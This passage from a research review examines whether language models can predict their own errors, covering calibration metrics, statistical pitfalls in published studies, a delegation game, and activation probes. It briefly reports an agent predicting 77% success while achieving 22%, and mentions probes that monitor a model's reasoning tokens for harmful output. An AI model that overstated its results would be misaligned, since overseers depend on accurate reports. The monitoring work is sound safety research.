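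Another result suggests how a generic estimate might still contain a little private information. During development, the researchers showed models the exact MMLU questions and asked them to predict the accuracy of another, named model. The predictions fitted the predictor's own accuracy (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). A model may judge difficulty partly by starting to work on the questions, even when it is asked about another model. The evidence is tentative because a related advantage for self-predictions on this test shrank from 0.17 in development to 0.03 on the final questions.

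Broader questions about ability do not seem to help predict failures. Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave ten models a psychological questionnaire with statements such as "I can usually handle whatever comes my way". The scores did not reliably match performance. But every model answered all the maths and common-sense questions correctly, so only the summarising task could have shown a link.

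### Confidence when the difficulty is in plain view

If self-reports track visible difficulty, they should be accurate when the question states how hard it is. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test made of such questions. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the real probability from US government life tables. It is easy to guess within 20 years for a man who has reached 80 and very hard to guess within one year for a newborn.

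When the allowed error in a guess widened from one year to 20 years, the real probability of being right rose by 82 percentage points, from 9.6% to 92.0%, but the models' average confidence rose by only 46, from 34.2% to 80.5%. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and find it in people too. Michael and colleagues explain that it can arise without a bias toward overconfidence, because a noisy estimate that follows difficulty imperfectly will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

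Stated confidence tracked the real probability much more closely in the five reasoning models, where the correlation averaged 0.94, than in the six ordinary chat models, where it averaged 0.48. The researchers also measured how much overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale from 0 (confidence fully adjusted to difficulty) to 1 (it did not adjust at all). DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05, while Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence averaged about 80%, scored 0.996.

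Older chat models could therefore miss difficulty even when the question stated it, so a simple version of the third view overestimates their ability to judge it. The reasoning models' success fits the view well but can't confirm it. A LifeEval question is equally hard for every model that knows the life tables, so a generic estimate of difficulty and real self-knowledge would give the same answer. The models may also have seen those tables in training, and one question format is limited evidence about others.

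### Predicting success at coding

Programming tasks are closer to the work that companies now give to AI agents. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. They turned off private reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before giving a number. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks they would solve above those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, except in the Claude family.

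A second experiment tested whether models learn about themselves from experience. A model received nine job offers in a row, each for one Python task. It earned a dollar if it accepted and succeeded, lost a dollar if it accepted and failed, and saw the outcome of each attempt before the next offer. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and repeated the experiment with 512 sequences of offers.

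Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline tasks, and by the fifth offer it was accepting about half. Its profits rose, but its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour. Among the models that made more money with experience, most of the gain came from accepting fewer tasks, and little came from choosing better ones. In Moran and Whiting's terms, failure moved the cutoff but hardly changed the scale. We would expect this if models had a general sense of difficulty but little idea of their own strengths.

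The third experiment tested ten models on 499 longer tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, which involves fixing faults in real software. The models could run commands and edit files, and after each step they estimated their chance of eventual success. Their estimates changed as they worked, often for the worse, so the estimates did not only reflect how the task looked at the start. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their AUROC rose at first, because their confidence grew quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, but later fell below its starting point as their confidence gradually rose on the failures too.

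Most of the OpenAI models became better at telling successes from failures as they worked. But only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than at the first step, and the models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found an even larger error after the work was finished, when a Gemini agent predicted 77% success but had achieved 22%.

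These results suggest that an agent's confidence depends on more than how hard the question looks, and that finished work doesn't reliably expose failure. An agent takes in new information as it works, but some of it, such as the fact that it has made progress, may raise its confidence whether or not the solution is right.

### Effort ratings and outside estimates of difficulty

The 38-task study contains evidence both for and against the third view. In its favour, the 12 models' effort ratings largely matched on which tasks took the most effort. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ranked the tasks by each model's average effort rating and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. W was 0.83 on the standard tasks and 0.81 on the hard ones, compared with 0.57 and 0.58 for confidence. Effort was therefore both the most useful rating overall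 and the one that differed least between models. Confidence and all the competence ratings also had higher AUROCs in subject domains whose tasks varied more in difficulty, as expected if these ratings mainly track difficulty.

Agreement alone doesn't show that the ratings are generic. Tasks that are hard for one model are usually hard for others, so 12 models with perfect self-knowledge would also produce similar rankings. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest another possibility, that effort separates the tasks more clearly and so gives a steadier ranking.

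Against the third view, they point out that larger models reported less effort on the same tasks. The rank correlation between model size and effort was −0.45 on the standard tasks and −0.25 on the hard ones. A rating that reflected only the question would not depend on the size of the model. But larger models could judge questions on the same scale as smaller ones and use different cutoffs for each rating, which would also lower their average. If a model subtracted two points from every effort rating, its ratings would identify its errors just as well. Self-esteem ratings predicted almost nothing, even though they had a stronger negative correlation with size (−0.54 on the standard tasks).

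A better test is whether self-reports still predict failure once difficulty is known from another source. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12 models, rate how hard each question would be for a typical language model and, separately, for a college graduate. They then measured how much adding a self-report to these ratings improved the prediction of correct answers. For comparison, they repeated this with prompt length in place of the difficulty ratings. The table shows the average improvement in McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$, the measure of fit used earlier in the study.

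| Tasks | Self-report | Added to prompt length | Added to difficulty for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Effort | 0.097 | 0.008 |
| | Ability | 0.065 | 0.008 |
| | Confidence | 0.061 | 0.010 |
| Hard | Effort | 0.095 | 0.009 |
| | Ability | 0.078 | 0.011 |
| | Confidence | 0.072 | 0.011 |

On the standard tasks, all three self-reports remained statistically significant in most models after each control for difficulty. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the self-reports reflect something deeper than surface difficulty. On the hard tasks, only ability remained significant in most models under every control. Effort was significant in only six of the 12 models after controlling for difficulty for a graduate, and confidence in only six after controlling for difficulty for a language model.

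The size of the improvement supports the third view more strongly than the significance tests do. Self-reported effort improved predictions beyond prompt length, but about nine tenths of that improvement disappeared after accounting for a difficulty rating from another model that had never seen the answer. Most of what these self-reports contributed was therefore available from the other model's rating.

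Claude Opus 4.7's ratings may capture much more than how hard a question looks, because it is stronger than the models in the study and may have worked out many of the answers, or noticed traps in the questions, before rating them. A weaker rater, or a group of people, would give a cleaner test of surface difficulty. With the graduate rating, the self-reports already added more on the standard tasks, 0.020 for effort and 0.018 for confidence.

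Evidence from inside models also limits the third view. Cencerrado and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that generalized to new sets of facts better than a predictor based on wording did.

### When a model departs from the usual pattern

A generic estimate of difficulty can be useful for a typical model, but it fails when a model is unusually good at questions that look hard or unusually bad at ones that look easy. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a small model on its drug records. The model may now correctly answer obscure dosing questions that most models get wrong, but still make mistakes in simple arithmetic. If its self-reports are based on what is generally difficult for language models, staff who rely on them to decide which answers to check will check the wrong ones.

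The effect can be large, for example, when three models rate 200 questions, half of which look easy and half hard, and all three give the same higher rating to every easy-looking question and the same lower rating to every hard-looking one.

| Model | Success on easy-looking questions | Success on hard-looking questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 90% | 40% | 0.77 |
| Equally good at both | 70% | 70% | 0.50 |
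| Specialised in the hard-looking kind | 60% | 80% | 0.38 |

The ratings are identical, and the two unusual models are more accurate overall than the typical one. But the specialised model's ratings predict its errors worse than chance, and someone who checked only its low-rated answers would find 20 of the 60.

The same weakness affects the choice between models. A system that sends each question to the most confident model relies on differences in confidence reflecting differences in ability. If the models share one scale of difficulty, the question will often go to the model with the lowest cutoff, which may just be the least cautious one.

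## How tasks, answer formats and metrics change the measured gap

Studies that compare recall with reasoning use different measures, questions and answer formats. Any of these can change AUROC by as much as the gaps the studies report. AUROC was 0.134 higher for retrieval in the 38-task study, while in Kale's study it was 0.145 higher for maths with GPT-5.4. Some of this disagreement may therefore come from how researchers built their tests.

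### Calibration favours recall while discrimination favours reasoning

In Kale's *Beyond Calibration*, whether failures are easier to predict on recall or on reasoning depends on the metric. The results allow eight comparisons of trivia with reasoning, covering two models, two kinds of reasoning (maths and logic) and two self-reports (before and after answering). Trivia had lower calibration error (ECE) in all eight, but also lower AUROC in six. The self-reports were therefore better on trivia for estimating how many answers in a batch were wrong, but usually worse for identifying which ones.

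The better calibration on trivia probably comes largely from higher accuracy. If a model states 85% confidence in every answer, its ECE is 0.05 on a test where it gets 80% of answers right and 0.35 on one where it gets 50% right.

Kale's scores suggest that accuracy did differ in this way. GPT-5.4's confidence before answering the logic puzzles had an ECE of 0.483. If the model was overconfident throughout, its accuracy was at most 52%, because confidence can't exceed 100%. The same argument gives at most 62% for maths. For trivia, the Brier score after answering (0.203) and the low AUROC imply an accuracy of roughly 75% or more. Kale doesn't report these accuracy figures, which are estimates from the published scores. They fit Michael and colleagues' finding that models are most overconfident on hard tests.

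Question difficulty can also affect AUROC. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains why with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. A model usually has the same evidence for rating an answer as it had for choosing it. On hard questions that evidence is weak, so the model makes more mistakes and has less to base its ratings on. Its AUROC can then be lower even if it uses all the evidence it has.

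Some researchers adjust for this. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) uses the ratio

$$M_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'},$$

where $d'$ measures how well the model tells right options from wrong ones, and meta-$d'$ is the value of $d'$ that would produce the observed ratings if the model used all its evidence. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings lose nothing, and a lower ratio means that they waste some of the evidence. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) offers an alternative for tasks where meta-$d'$ is undefined. It takes the information that the ratings carry about correctness and divides it by the total uncertainty about correctness. By this measure, the least accurate model in the study had the most informative ratings, and efficiency varied between subjects. Neither Kale nor Bhattacharyya and colleagues use such an adjustment, so their AUROCs mix the quality of the self-report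 with the quality of the evidence behind it.

### Three tasks stand in for recall

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested retrieval with only three tasks: two sets of 75 periodic-table questions and the 500 questions from AA-Omniscience. The periodic table is a school topic that models recall well, AA-Omniscience tests facts that most models can't recall, and none of the tasks covers ordinary trivia. The periodic-table questions that add a small manipulation, such as asking which element has one more proton than nitrogen, are also a doubtful test of recall. The researchers counted this task as both retrieval and mathematical reasoning.

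With 12 models and three tasks, the regression has at most 36 observations of retrieval. It includes a term for each model but not for each task. If self-reports predict failures better on AA-Omniscience for some reason unrelated to recall, perhaps because its subjects vary so much in obscurity, all 12 models will show the improvement, and the regression will count it as 12 independent observations.

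How much this matters depends on how far tasks of the same type differ. Suppose their AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.10. The average of three retrieval tasks then has a standard error of $0.10/\sqrt{3} = 0.058$, and the average of the ten commonsense tasks has one of $0.10/\sqrt{10} = 0.032$. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.058^2 + 0.032^2} = 0.066,$$

compared with 0.023 in the published regression. The 0.134 advantage would be only about twice its standard error, which is borderline with so few tasks. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the advantage would be about four times its standard error and much safer.

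Other studies have the same weakness. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) also uses a regression with a term for models only, and warns that its analysis does not account for questions shared between conditions.

The choice of recall questions can change the outcome within a single study. Kale had native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, write 201 questions about local events reported by Marathi news outlets. On these questions, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.287, about the same as its 0.286 on logic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of 0.255, much worse than its 0.108 on maths. If these questions had been the recall test, recall would not have been better calibrated than reasoning in every comparison.

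Discrimination was also poor on the local questions, with AUROCs of 0.579 for GPT-5.4 and 0.616 for Claude after answering. Language alone does not explain the drop in calibration, since translating the ordinary trivia into Marathi raised ECE by at most 0.051. Kale cautions that the local and translated questions differ in several ways besides locality. Still, the result counts against a simple version of the familiarity explanation, in which models easily notice that they know little about an obscure subject. If every question in a set is obscure, a model can't use a feeling of unfamiliarity to tell which few it will get right.

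### Too few errors, and false ones

On the periodic-table questions that need only memory, the models averaged 93% accuracy. That leaves about five wrong answers out of 75, and an AUROC based on five errors is very imprecise. If ratings have no connection with correctness, the standard error of AUROC is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_r + n_w + 1}{12\, n_r n_w}},$$

where $n_r$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. For 70 right and five wrong, this is $\sqrt{76/4200}$, or about 0.13. Purely random ratings would often score 0.63 or 0.37.

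A second problem is that the regression uses whichever of the seven ratings scored highest on each task. The highest of seven independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.134, seven ratings of pure noise would therefore produce a best AUROC of about 0.5 + 1.35 × 0.134, or 0.68. That is higher than the 0.64 the regression predicts for a typical commonsense task.

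Real ratings are correlated and contain ties, both of which reduce the inflation. If each pair of ratings had a correlation of 0.5, the expected best score would be about 0.63. If the ratings were independent but 90% of answers shared the same value on each scale, it would be about 0.60. Such ties are likely on easy questions, where models often give the top rating.

The table applies the same calculation to the three retrieval tasks and to four commonsense tasks. The standard errors and best scores were calculated for this reference, not taken from the study, and assume independent ratings without ties. The 20% accuracy for AA-Omniscience is an assumption based on the main models' scores.

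| Task | Type | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error | Best of seven noise ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic table, memory only | Retrieval | 75 | 93% | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Periodic table, with manipulation | Retrieval | 75 | 73% | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| AA-Omniscience | Retrieval | 500 | 20% | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Recognising unanswerable questions | Commonsense | 46 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Physical intuition | Commonsense | 81 | 86% | 0.09 | 0.63 |
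| Commonsense reasoning | Commonsense | 150 | 82% | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Spotting anachronisms | Commonsense | 150 | 69% | 0.05 | 0.57 |

The last column averages 0.61 for both types. Picking the best of seven ratings therefore inflates the scores, but on these figures it does not favour retrieval, so it can't explain much of the 0.134 gap.

The models' average accuracy is 93%, but some may have made only one or two errors, in which case choosing the best of seven ratings inflates the result more. With a single error, a random rating is equally likely to place it anywhere in the ranking, so the best of seven would average 7/8, or about 0.88. Choosing the best rating on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half would remove this bias, but the estimate would still be imprecise.

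Strict grading can distort the comparison in the opposite direction by marking correct answers to reasoning questions wrong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues graded the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam by exact string match, which they note may be stricter than the test's original method. An exact match rule would mark 0.5 wrong if the answer key has 1/2. They graded AA-Omniscience with a language model, which can accept a correct answer in different words.

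Suppose a fraction $f$ of the answers marked wrong are really right, and their ratings are like those of other right answers. The ratings can't separate these from the answers marked right, so the measured AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-f)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + 0.5f.$$

A true AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.77 if a tenth of the answers marked wrong are actually correct, and to 0.74 if a fifth are. Nobody has published that fraction for these questions, but such grading errors would make maths failures look harder to predict than they are.

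### Mixing easy and hard questions

AUROC rises when a test mixes easy and hard questions that a model can tell apart. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows how by splitting the pairs of right and wrong answers into those from the same group and those from different groups:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

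Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs that come from the same group. In that paper a group is a set of attempts at one problem, but the formula also holds if each group is a task.

The three retrieval tasks show how large the effect can be. With the accuracies in the table above, a model gives 225 right answers and 425 wrong ones, which makes 95,625 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. More than half of these, 50,000, pair a right answer about the periodic table with a wrong answer from AA-Omniscience. A model that rated all periodic-table answers 9 and all AA-Omniscience answers 3 would rank the right answer higher in all 50,000, and its pooled AUROC would be 0.75. Yet its AUROC within each task would be exactly 0.5, because its ratings wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the same task.

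This probably explains why two figures for retrieval in the 38-task study differ so much. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues pooled each model's answers across the three tasks, the ability rating had an average AUROC of 0.878. The regression, which scores each task separately, implies only about 0.77, even though it can use a different rating for each task, which should raise the score. If a model had an AUROC of 0.77 within each task and rated every periodic-table answer above every AA-Omniscience answer, its pooled AUROC would be 0.87, close to the published 0.878.

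Pooling tasks also widens the gap between retrieval and maths. The pooled scores are 0.878 for retrieval and 0.633 for maths, a gap of 0.245, compared with 0.130 in the regression. Nearly half of the pooled gap therefore seems to come from mixing tasks. Pooling raised the maths score only a little, perhaps because the models' ratings did not track which maths tasks were harder.

The same effect probably explains why AUROCs were higher in subject domains whose tasks varied more in difficulty (rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.54 for confidence and the competence ratings). Wide variation in difficulty may also have contributed to the high AUROCs for reasoning models on competition maths, so the effect can favour either side of the dispute.

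One method can beat another on pooled data while losing on the separate parts. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. For this reason, *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) gives pooled AUROCs only for completeness.

Scoring each task separately does not completely remove the problem, because questions within a task also differ in difficulty. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) had models solve each question several times and measured certainty from their token scores. For one such measure, the AUROC was 0.801 for pairs of right and wrong answers to different questions, but only 0.583 for pairs from the same question. On average, 99.05% of pairs came from different questions, so the pooled AUROC of 0.799 barely reflected the weaker result.

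When a test has only one attempt per question, AUROC compares only answers to different questions, so it alone can't show whether a rating reflects the particular answer or only the difficulty of the question. Most results on recall and reasoning come from such tests.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that an agent's step in a successful run may get a higher rating because the task is easy or because the run is nearly over, so it compares successful and failed attempts at the same task after the same number of steps. Researchers could apply the same principle to factual and mathematical questions by asking each one repeatedly and comparing correct answers only with incorrect answers to the same question. This would test whether a model recognises a bad answer rather than just a hard question. It would leave out facts that a model always gets wrong, so it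 could complement the usual AUROC but not replace it.

### A game that separates the type of question from its format

Recall tests often ask for a short answer, while many reasoning tests offer a list of options. To separate the effect of the task from that of the answer format, Christopher Ackerman used a game in which a model decides whether to answer a question itself or delegate it to a teammate. The game measures whether the model can act on a sense of its own reliability, without requiring it to give a rating.

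Each model first took a test without the option to delegate, which showed which questions it could answer. In the game, it saw the teammate's results on 50 other questions, then chose whether to answer or delegate each new question to get as many right as possible for the team. A model with useful self-knowledge should delegate the questions it would get wrong, so its accuracy on the questions it keeps should exceed its accuracy on the full test.

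An interim report, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, gives results for 11 models. Eight improved by more than chance on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that require reasoning, but only two did on SimpleQA, a set of short-answer factual questions. The two sets differ in format as well as in the kind of thinking they require, so the results may not show that models judge their reasoning better than their recall.

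Ackerman therefore made a version of each set in the other format. GPSA contains the GPQA questions without the options, and SimpleMC contains the SimpleQA questions with wrong options written by Claude Opus 4. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when given options, while success on the science questions became much rarer without them. The format explained more of the original difference than the type of question did.

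The options seem to have helped in two ways. One was by changing the models' tendency to answer rather than delegate. Some models delegated too many questions and others too few, and they were especially unlikely to delegate science questions when given no options. Ackerman suggests that several unfamiliar options may help a model detect that it lacks the answer.

The other concerns answers that changed between the first test and the game. When a model is unsure, a small change in the prompt can change its answer. With four options, a new guess has at least a 25% chance of being right, but a guess at an obscure name or date is almost always wrong. Changed answers therefore did more harm on SimpleQA, where they lowered accuracy in the game even when a model had chosen sensibly which questions to keep. Ackerman attributes GPT-4o's failure on SimpleQA to overconfidence, DeepSeek's to changed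 answers, and Grok 3's to both underconfidence and changed answers.

A better measure of self-knowledge should depend less on both. Ackerman used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the choice to keep or delegate a question with whether the model got it right in the first test:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{k_r d_w - k_w d_r}{\sqrt{(k_r+k_w)(d_r+d_w)(k_r+d_r)(k_w+d_w)}}.$$

Here $k$ and $d$ count the questions kept and delegated, and the subscripts $r$ and $w$ mark those the model had got right or wrong. The coefficient is 1 if the model keeps exactly the questions it got right and 0 if its choices are unrelated to its results.

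Suppose two models each get 40 of 100 questions right in the first test. A cautious model keeps 50 questions, including 30 it got right, so its accuracy rises from 40% to 60%. A bold model keeps 90, including all 40 it got right, so its accuracy rises only to 44%. The cautious model's gain is about 4.5 times as large, but the correlations between keeping a question and having answered it correctly are much closer, at 0.41 and 0.27. If five of the cautious model's 30 right answers change to wrong ones during the game, its gain falls from 20 points to 10. Its correlation stays the same because it is calculated from the first-test answers.

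On this measure, the four sets of questions differed much less. Most models showed some self-knowledge on every set, though the highest correlation was only 0.32. The original contrast between eight successes and two therefore came mostly from how Ackerman had measured success.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; ICLR 2026) supports this with more models and better controls. Ackerman tested 17 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, and controlled for clues to difficulty such as the question's length and topic. There was no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions (p = 0.32) or between multiple-choice and short-answer questions (p = 0.08). A more sensitive measure, available only for multiple-choice questions, replaced correctness with how uncertain the model's token probabilities had been in the first test. Factual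 and reasoning questions again showed no significant difference (p = 0.59).

The comparison is unusually fair because the factual and reasoning questions were similarly difficult. In multiple-choice form, accuracy averaged 48% and differed by only 0.1 percentage points between the two types. In short-answer form, it averaged 22.8% and was 4.3 points higher on factual questions than on reasoning questions.

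These results are only moderate evidence that recall and reasoning are equally predictable. The difference was not significant, but it could be real and too small to detect, particularly since the correlations were modest, reaching at most 0.3 for the measure based on correctness and nearly 0.5 for the more sensitive one. Ackerman also excluded short-answer questions that a model declined to answer, which removed some of the failures that were easiest to predict. Because the models chose before doing most of the work, the game provides little evidence about whether finished reasoning helps them judge an answer.

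The models' choices in the game also don't necessarily match their self-reports. Ackerman separately asked some of the models how confident they were that they would answer correctly. In most cases, these ratings followed visible clues to difficulty more closely, and the uncertainty in the models' token probabilities less closely, than their choices in the game did. Stated confidence could therefore show a difference between recall and reasoning even if the underlying signal were equally good for both.

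### Answer options in the 38-task study

The main evidence for recall also mixes question type with answer format. In the 38-task study, all three retrieval tasks required a free answer, while all ten commonsense tasks, the reference category in the regression, had the model choose from options or answer yes or no.

Giving a model answer options can lower AUROC because some guesses succeed. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, and its ratings perfectly separate the known answers from the guesses. Lucky and unlucky guesses then get the same low rating. If the model's accuracy is 70%, its AUROC can be no higher than 0.79 on yes-or-no questions and 0.93 on questions with four options. With free answers, where guesses almost never succeed, it can approach 1. Part of retrieval's advantage over commonsense could therefore come from the absence of lucky guesses.

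This also affects the delegation game, but there the options had an opposite effect too, because they helped models identify gaps in their knowledge and made changed answers less harmful. Which effect is larger probably depends on the model and on whether it reports before or after answering.

The results for maths suggest that format does not fully explain the gap. Most of the mathematical tasks also required free answers or working code, yet their AUROC in the regression is only 0.004 above that of the commonsense tasks. Retrieval and maths tasks differ much less in format, but the gap between them is still 0.130. That gap depends on the same three retrieval tasks, one of which also counts as maths, and strict grading may have lowered the score for maths. Ackerman's four sets of questions would allow a cleaner comparison if models answered them and then rated their own answers, because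 each type of question comes in both formats and the difficulty is nearly equal.

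## Whether training or internal signals can close the gap

A low AUROC on reasoning tasks has two possible causes. The model may have information about its errors that its rating doesn't reflect, which training might fix. Or it may lack that information, in which case teaching it to report better wouldn't help. Because either cause could produce a low AUROC, the result doesn't establish the ceiling that Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspect.

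Probes can help distinguish a model that lacks information about its errors from one that has the information but doesn't report it. If a probe separates right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does, the model's activations contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. A probe's failure is less conclusive, because the information might be in a form, or at a point in the text, that the probe doesn't cover.

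### What probes find that ratings leave out

Kale ran this test on the five open models in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*. Kale asked each model for its confidence before and after it answered, recorded its activations at the end of each of these prompts, and trained logistic regression probes on them to predict whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much the probes improved on stated confidence, averaged over the models. A negative change in ECE is an improvement.

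| Questions | AUROC, before answering | AUROC, after answering | ECE, before answering | ECE, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Logic | +0.09 | +0.15 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Maths | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

The models' ratings left out useful information in all three domains. The gain in AUROC measured after answering was larger on logic than on recall, so part of recall's lead over logic came from poor reporting. The gain was smallest on maths, so recall's lead over maths grew slightly.

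The models differ in a way the averages don't show. These are the AUROCs of stated confidence after answering, followed by those of the probe at its best layer. Choosing the best of three or four layers slightly inflates the probes' AUROCs.

| Model | Recall | Logic | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.57 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3 7B | 0.60 → 0.77 | 0.59 → 0.70 | 0.53 → 0.58 |
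| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.64 → 0.77 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.65 → 0.71 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.65 → 0.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.71 → 0.78 | 0.63 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.75 |

Probes did about equally well on recall in every model, but they did much better on logic in the two largest models. In the 32-billion-parameter model, they did no better on recall than on logic, and only slightly better on recall than on maths. Because the ceiling on probe performance varies this much between models, it probably isn't a property of the task.

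Calibration improved least on maths, but this is weak evidence about what the models' activations contain. In a comparison of probe designs, the post-answer probe had an ECE of 0.224 on maths, compared with 0.104 on recall. A predictor that ignored the activations and assigned every answer the average success rate would have an ECE near zero. The maths probes had therefore probably overfitted to quirks of their training examples, which made them overconfident on new ones.

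Kale may also have read the activations in the wrong place. Orgad, Toker and colleagues found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that signals of error are strongest at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, moving the probe from the last token of the response to the answer raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on a set of maths problems. A Llama model also had a higher AUROC on maths (0.95) than on trivia (0.83). The models are old, and errors on the maths set may have been unusually easy to predict, but these results are hard to reconcile with a low limit on error prediction for all mathematics.

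Orgad and colleagues also found that probes transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Between other tasks, the probes rarely outperformed token probabilities.

In a long solution, the signal may be spread across many tokens. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, applied probes to every token of a model's reasoning. When the probes predicted whether a response would be harmful, their scores changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Combining all the tokens by taking maximum values raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.925. On maths problems, the scores for correct and incorrect solutions moved apart as the reasoning went on, which suggests that probing a single position could miss useful evidence there too.

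### Making a post-answer signal work before the answer

Post-answer probes have a practical drawback, which is that the model must first write the answer. By Kale's estimate, that makes them 2.2 to 2.5 times as expensive as probes that need only the question. Kale's alternative, called future confidence distillation, uses the finished answers only during training:

1. The model answers a set of questions, and the researcher stores its activations from before and after each answer.
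2. A probe learns to predict correctness from the post-answer activations. For each answer it gives a probability $t_i$.
3. A second predictor learns to estimate $t_i$ from the pre-answer activations $h_i$, by minimising $\sum_i (D(h_i) - t_i)^2$.
4. In use, only the second predictor $D$ runs, and it needs only the question.

The table compares this predictor's AUROC with those of the post-answer probe and an ordinary pre-answer probe trained directly on right and wrong answers.

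| Questions | Ordinary pre-answer probe | Distilled predictor | Post-answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Kale reports that distillation recovered 66% of the difference between the two probes on recall, 59% on logic and 32% on maths. The averages in the table give 58%, 72% and 53% instead, with maths still the lowest. The figures may differ because Kale calculated the recovery for each model before averaging.

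The distilled predictor has the same input as the ordinary pre-answer probe, with no extra information from the answers, so it probably does better because its training targets are less noisy. If a model would answer a question correctly seven times in ten, the ordinary probe's training data labels that question either right or wrong, while the distilled predictor's target is a probability that can fall in between. Some of the advantage that seemed to come from seeing the finished work was therefore available before the model answered.

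Kale describes the method as needing few examples, since it beat the ordinary probe with as few as 25. But the post-answer probe that supplied the targets had trained on the full set of graded answers, so the two methods didn't rely on equal amounts of grading. The distilled predictors worked on new datasets from the same domain, at least with enough training examples, but showed no consistent benefit when transferred across recall, logic and maths.

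### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

If the activations contain more information than the rating, some of it is lost before the model writes the number. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B forms a representation of confidence at the line break after its answer. They traced information moving from the answer to the line break in layers 22 to 28, then from the line break to the position where the rating begins in layers 30 to 36.

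Blocking the rating position's access to the line break changed the first token of the rating in about 21% of cases. Blocking its access to the question and answer changed the rating only about 10% of the time, no more than in a control test. The model therefore seems mostly to retrieve a judgement it has already formed rather than reassess the answer when asked.

The line break played the same role on maths problems as on MMLU's academic questions, so there is no sign that models lack a mechanism for reporting confidence on reasoning tasks. In Magistral Small, a model trained to reason, confidence information was also spread through the written reasoning.

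The stored judgement contains information beyond token probabilities, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Yet the average probability of the answer's tokens predicted correctness slightly better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

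Confidence ratings appear to be too high partly because a small set of components in the model pushes them up. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two models with 3 billion parameters on factual questions. The researchers took wrong answers that the models had rated confidently, replaced each with the true answer, and kept the cases in which the model's preference for a high rating fell sharply. They then traced which components were responsible. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections in either model accounted for about three quarters of the effect, and the main components were largely the same on different sets of questions.

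These components responded to whether an answer was the model's own, and hardly at all to whether it was true. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, a model had wrongly answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the truth ("politician"), a plausible mistake ("priest") and nonsense ("board game"). Across all the questions, each kind of replacement lowered the preference for a high rating by about the same amount. In other cases, where the true answer raised the model's confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different. So the models did respond to the truth in some way, but a separate bias towards their own answers could outweigh it.

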